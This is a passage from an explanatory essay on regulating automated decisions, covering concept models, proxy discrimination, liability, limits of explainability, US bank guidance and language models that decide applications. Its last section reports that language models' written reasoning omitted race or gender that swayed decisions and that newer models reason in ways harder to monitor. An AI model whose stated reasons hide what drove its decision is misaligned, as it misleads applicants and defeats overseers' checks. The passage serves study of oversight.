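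The rules catch only predicted concepts that don't make sense together. The study shows two other misclassified signs that would have passed. In one, the model missed the construction symbol on a roadwork sign and mistook it for a yield sign, which has the same colours and shape. In the other, it got seven concepts wrong on a badly degraded picture of an ice warning, but the resulting set coherently described a "keep right" sign. A hiring model could likewise predict a consistent set of concepts for an applicant to whom none of them apply.

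The results for one model on 12,630 test pictures show which stage needs inspection.

| | All concepts right | At least one concept wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sign right | 12,288 | 57 |
| Sign wrong | 0 | 285 |

The model never misclassified a sign when it got all the concepts right, so an inspector could concentrate on the concept predictor. But nobody can read that stage, and Costa de Araujo and colleagues accept that it can still be considered a black box. The model also classified 57 pictures correctly on the basis of at least one false concept, which is a problem for a regulator who wants true reasons. Ordinary accuracy tests would count all 57 as successes.

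### Road signs, birds and loan applications

Traffic signs are nearly ideal for a concept model, because people designed them from a small set of colours, shapes and symbols. Even so, the concept model made almost three times as many errors as an ordinary network, with average accuracy of 97.34% compared with 99.06%. Costa de Araujo and colleagues attribute the loss partly to using yes-or-no concept values, which they chose to prevent leakage, and partly to a lack of fine-tuning. They expect more trouble with pedestrians, whose defining features are much harder to list.

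Most decisions covered by explanation laws are even further from this ideal. A lender's data already has named features, so a scorecard can use them directly and a concept layer adds little. Concept models could help more with CVs and with the medical letters that accompany benefit claims, but researchers have tested them mainly on birds, X-rays and everyday objects. It is harder to check whether an applicant has "relevant experience" than whether a sparrow has a striped breast, so a legal duty to use concept models would make most sense where a statute already defines the concepts.

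### Proxies and the choice of concepts

Banning a concept does not remove its influence if the model uses another concept correlated with it. The hiring model that scores applicants on relevant experience, a required licence and long career gaps has no concept for sex, and the employer may never have recorded anyone's sex. But if women more often have long career gaps, the model will still score them lower on average.

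The weighted sum lets a regulator measure this exactly. The difference between the average scores of women (W) and men (M) is

$$\bar s_W-\bar s_M=\sum_j w_j\,(\bar c_{j,W}-\bar c_{j,M})$$

where w_j is the weight of concept j and the bars mark averages within each group. Here is a hypothetical set of applicants:

| Concept | Weight | Men's average | Women's average | Effect on women's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
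| Relevant experience | 1.5 | 0.70 | 0.68 | −0.03 |
| Required licence | 2.0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | +0.10 |
| Long career gap | −1.0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | −0.30 |
| Total | | | | −0.23 |

The career gap accounts for more than the whole difference. The regulator can ask the employer for evidence that people with gaps do the job worse, and can recalculate who would have got an interview without that line. SHAP scores for a black box also add up to its output, so a regulator could break down the average difference in the same way. But for a CV, the items would be individual words, and their shares would depend on the comparison group.

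Finding a difference in outcomes between groups requires only the results for many people and their group membership, not a readable model. *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, describes evidence of systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, and of others that flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Comparing rates between groups would expose the first problem in any kind of model. Establishing the second requires looking at the grounds for flagging each worker, and a readable model helps with that.

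The breakdown is only as reliable as the concept values. Costa de Araujo and colleagues warn that when concepts are highly correlated, it is hard to tell whether a model has learned each one separately. The same applies when a concept is correlated with a protected trait. If most of the career gaps in an employer's old CVs belonged to women, the concept predictor may have learned to predict gaps from signs of sex. A tester could check by comparing its predictions for men and women whose actual gaps are equally long.

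Someone also has to choose the concepts, and leaving one out can disadvantage people as much as including one. The hiring model has no concept for the reason behind an employment gap, so it treats someone who raised children like someone who gave up looking for work. Adding "gap spent caring for children" would let the employer excuse such gaps, but the model would then record a fact closely tied to sex. A regulator could prescribe the list of concepts, but every employer might then reject the same people. Requiring employers to publish and defend their own lists seems safer, and it would give them the duty of justification that Górski wants.

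### Models that are readable only in form

Requiring interpretable models would also reward companies for making black-box models look interpretable. Even the model that won an award in the FICO challenge uses an outside agency's risk estimate as one of its 23 features. Its users can see how many points the estimate is worth, but not how the agency arrived at it.

A lender could train a black-box model, enter its output on a scorecard as "internal risk estimate" and give that line most of the points. The scorecard would be short and its arithmetic correct, but the main reason for many refusals would be a number nobody could explain. An employer could do the same with a concept called "overall suitability". Counting lines or concepts would not expose either trick, so a workable rule would have to require that an outsider can check each line against a document or a stated definition.

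### Records and responsibility

An investigator reconstructing a disputed decision has to know what state the system was in at the time. Jankov and Piernot point out in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* (November 2026) that a decision usually comes from a chain of models, data sources, business rules and human interventions that different organisations control. Companies often log an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, configuration, threshold or later processing. Suppliers also update the models they host, so a system that a company tested in spring may behave differently in autumn.

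With good records, an investigator can usually reconstruct a decision made by any design, even a black box, by rerunning the saved version with the same inputs and settings. Designs differ in how much the company has to keep. For a scorecard, one page and four facts about the applicant are enough for anyone to redo the sum by hand years later. With a concept model, the logged concept values are enough to recompute the decision, but not to find out why the software predicted 0.2 for a licence that the applicant held. For that, the investigator needs the saved concept predictor and the original CV. The log should also record any concept that a recruiter changed, since otherwise the recalculated score will not match the decision.

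Jankov and Piernot note that the organisation with the legal duty to explain often doesn't hold the evidence. On a related problem, the Joint Committee on Human Rights objects that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, even though those users are often less able to find or prevent harm. The committee wants responsibility to fall on whoever can best prevent the harm.

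A concept model can help identify that party. If a supplier built the concept predictor and the employer set the weights, the supplier made the mistake about the licence and the employer chose the penalty for career gaps. Responsibility is harder to divide if the supplier trained both parts together, because each part then compensates for the other. A low weight on licences might reflect the employer's needs or the predictor's tendency to miss them. The supplier's contract may also shift the cost of a mistake to the employer even when the log traces it to the supplier, so the evidence is useful only if the law lets someone act on it.

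### Can a simple explanation be fully accurate?

Some of the demands that regulators make may be impossible to meet. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, argues this with algorithmic information theory, the study of how briefly a computer program can describe something. Rao measures the complexity K(f) of a model f as the length, in bits, of the shortest program that gives the same output as f for every input. An explanation is a second function g that imitates f, and people can understand it only if K(g) is no more than some limit k. The smallest error that an understandable explanation can have is then

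$$\varepsilon_f(k)=\inf_{g:\;K(g)\le k}\mathcal{E}(f,g)$$

where 𝓔 measures how far the outputs of g are from those of f, on average or in the worst case. If k is below K(f), no understandable explanation can match f everywhere, since it would then be a program for f shorter than the shortest one. Rao concludes that no regulatory framework can pursue unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can understand and negligible error all at once. It has to restrict the models, tolerate some error or give up on human understanding.

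The first step is sound, but it is nearly true by definition. A regulator needs to know how large the error is, and the proof is weak on this point. Its lower bound is the smallest distance between two different outputs. For a model that answers only yes or no, that distance is 1 however simple or complex the model is, so the bound shows only that the explanation is wrong for at least one possible input. Few regulators would object to a small decision tree that agreed with a neural network about all but one applicant in ten million, but that tree would fail this test.

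Rao also assumes that an explanation has to imitate the whole model, and that a single number of bits can measure what people can understand. The laws on refused applicants require something narrower. A lender that truthfully names its four principal reasons complies with Regulation B without giving the applicant a simplified copy of its model. Rao considers Article 13 of the AI Act potentially contradictory because it requires both interpretable output and accuracy. But a recruiter can interpret a match score and use it appropriately without being able to predict every score. The limit applies most directly to the top level of Bibal and colleagues' scale, which requires the whole model to be understandable.

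Rao accepts that explaining a model's behaviour near one case is easier, and recommends setting different requirements for different purposes. However, the paper's theorem on local explanations is too broad. The proof is convincing for a neighbourhood so small that the output barely changes. For larger neighbourhoods, it relies on a program that returns the right value for each subregion, but it does not count the bits needed to store those values.

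The limit does not apply to a short scorecard, because the scorecard is its own explanation and the explanation therefore has no error. In Rao's terms, the regulator has restricted the models. An additive model with hundreds of intricate surfaces is also its own exact explanation, but the limit still applies because the model is too long for anyone to take in.

A concept model makes decisions in two stages, and only the second can be explained both simply and exactly. The first stage uses a large neural network to derive concepts from a CV, and any simple account of how it does so will be wrong for some CVs. The second stage combines those concepts in a short weighted sum to reach the decision. A regulator can accept this limit by requiring exact reasons for the second stage and a tested error rate for the first.

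### What American bank supervisors require

Rao's examples of demanding rules include SR 11-7, the guidance on models that American bank supervisors had used since 2011. In April 2026 the three main federal supervisors replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which they expect to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They state that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism", although they can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices.

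The supervisors let banks choose which kind of model to use, but they list complexity among the factors that increase a model's inherent risk and expect more rigorous testing of complex models. This gives banks a mild reason to prefer simple ones. Where it isn't practical to examine the theory behind a model, the supervisors suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. A bank could therefore compare a black box with a scorecard without explaining any of the black box's outputs. Rudin's weaker rule would require the bank to report that comparison.

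Banks also buy models from suppliers that keep their code, data or methods secret. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies consider it sound practice for a bank to understand the design, development data and performance of a model it buys. But their guidance is not enforceable, so a bank that fails to get this information has not broken a rule.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three agencies, supervises national banks. It announced the change in its *Model Risk Management* (2026) and simultaneously withdrew its 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring models. Lenders must still give reasons under ECOA and Regulation B.

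The agencies left generative AI, which includes language models, out of the April guidance because it is new and changing quickly, and said they planned to request information about banks' use of it. The OCC (2026) has since given its examiners a framework for assessing banks' use of "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI, in areas that include credit decisions. Its 16 components include documentation and auditability, testing, and supplier risk, but interpretability is not a component of its own. State agencies, which supervise about 79% of American banks, have similar material. Pape (2026), in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, reports that their umbrella group has published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

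### When a language model makes the decision

A language model can read an application, decide on it and write out its reasons. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in the written reasoning for decisions that changed with those traits, so an inspector who relies on this record can miss factors that affected the decision. Developers now expect such records to become less informative. Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

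Researchers have lowered their ambitions for the obvious alternative, inspecting the model's internal activity. Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim for a full understanding of how neural networks work. According to Lindsey, it now concentrates on work likely to help with safety within 6 to 18 months, such as catching misbehaviour that a model doesn't put into words and finding its causes. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes a similar change that Google DeepMind's team made a year earlier. Regulations should therefore not depend on a complete account of how a language model reached a decision, since the people best placed to produce one no longer make it their main goal.

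Narrower tools could still help an investigation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) presents a method that trains one language model to describe another model's internal state in words, and a further model to reconstruct that state from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. The descriptions can reveal user traits, such as gender, that the model being described could infer from context.

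An inspector who found such a description while a bank's system was assessing a loan would have evidence that the system had inferred the applicant's sex, even if the application never mentioned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note, however, that the training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Nor would the description prove that the applicant's sex affected the decision. To test that, the inspector would have to change the cues to the applicant's sex and rerun the application, which requires no access to the model's internal state.

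Access is a further obstacle. Orgad and colleagues point out that most interpretability methods require a model's weights and internal activity, which companies keep private for many of the most powerful models. Without the developer's help, neither a bank that rents such a model nor its supervisor could apply these methods. Some banks are nevertheless working on the problem. In *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability*, Cesa and Cardona Castellanos (2026) interview two Barclays analysts about their method for monitoring AI through its internal mechanisms.

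A bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using the language model only to extract facts from an applicant's documents and making the decision with a scorecard. An inspector can then read the scorecard and check a sample of the extracted facts against the documents. The April guidance would cover the scorecard but not the language model, so the supervisors would still need a separate standard for an acceptable rate of extraction errors.
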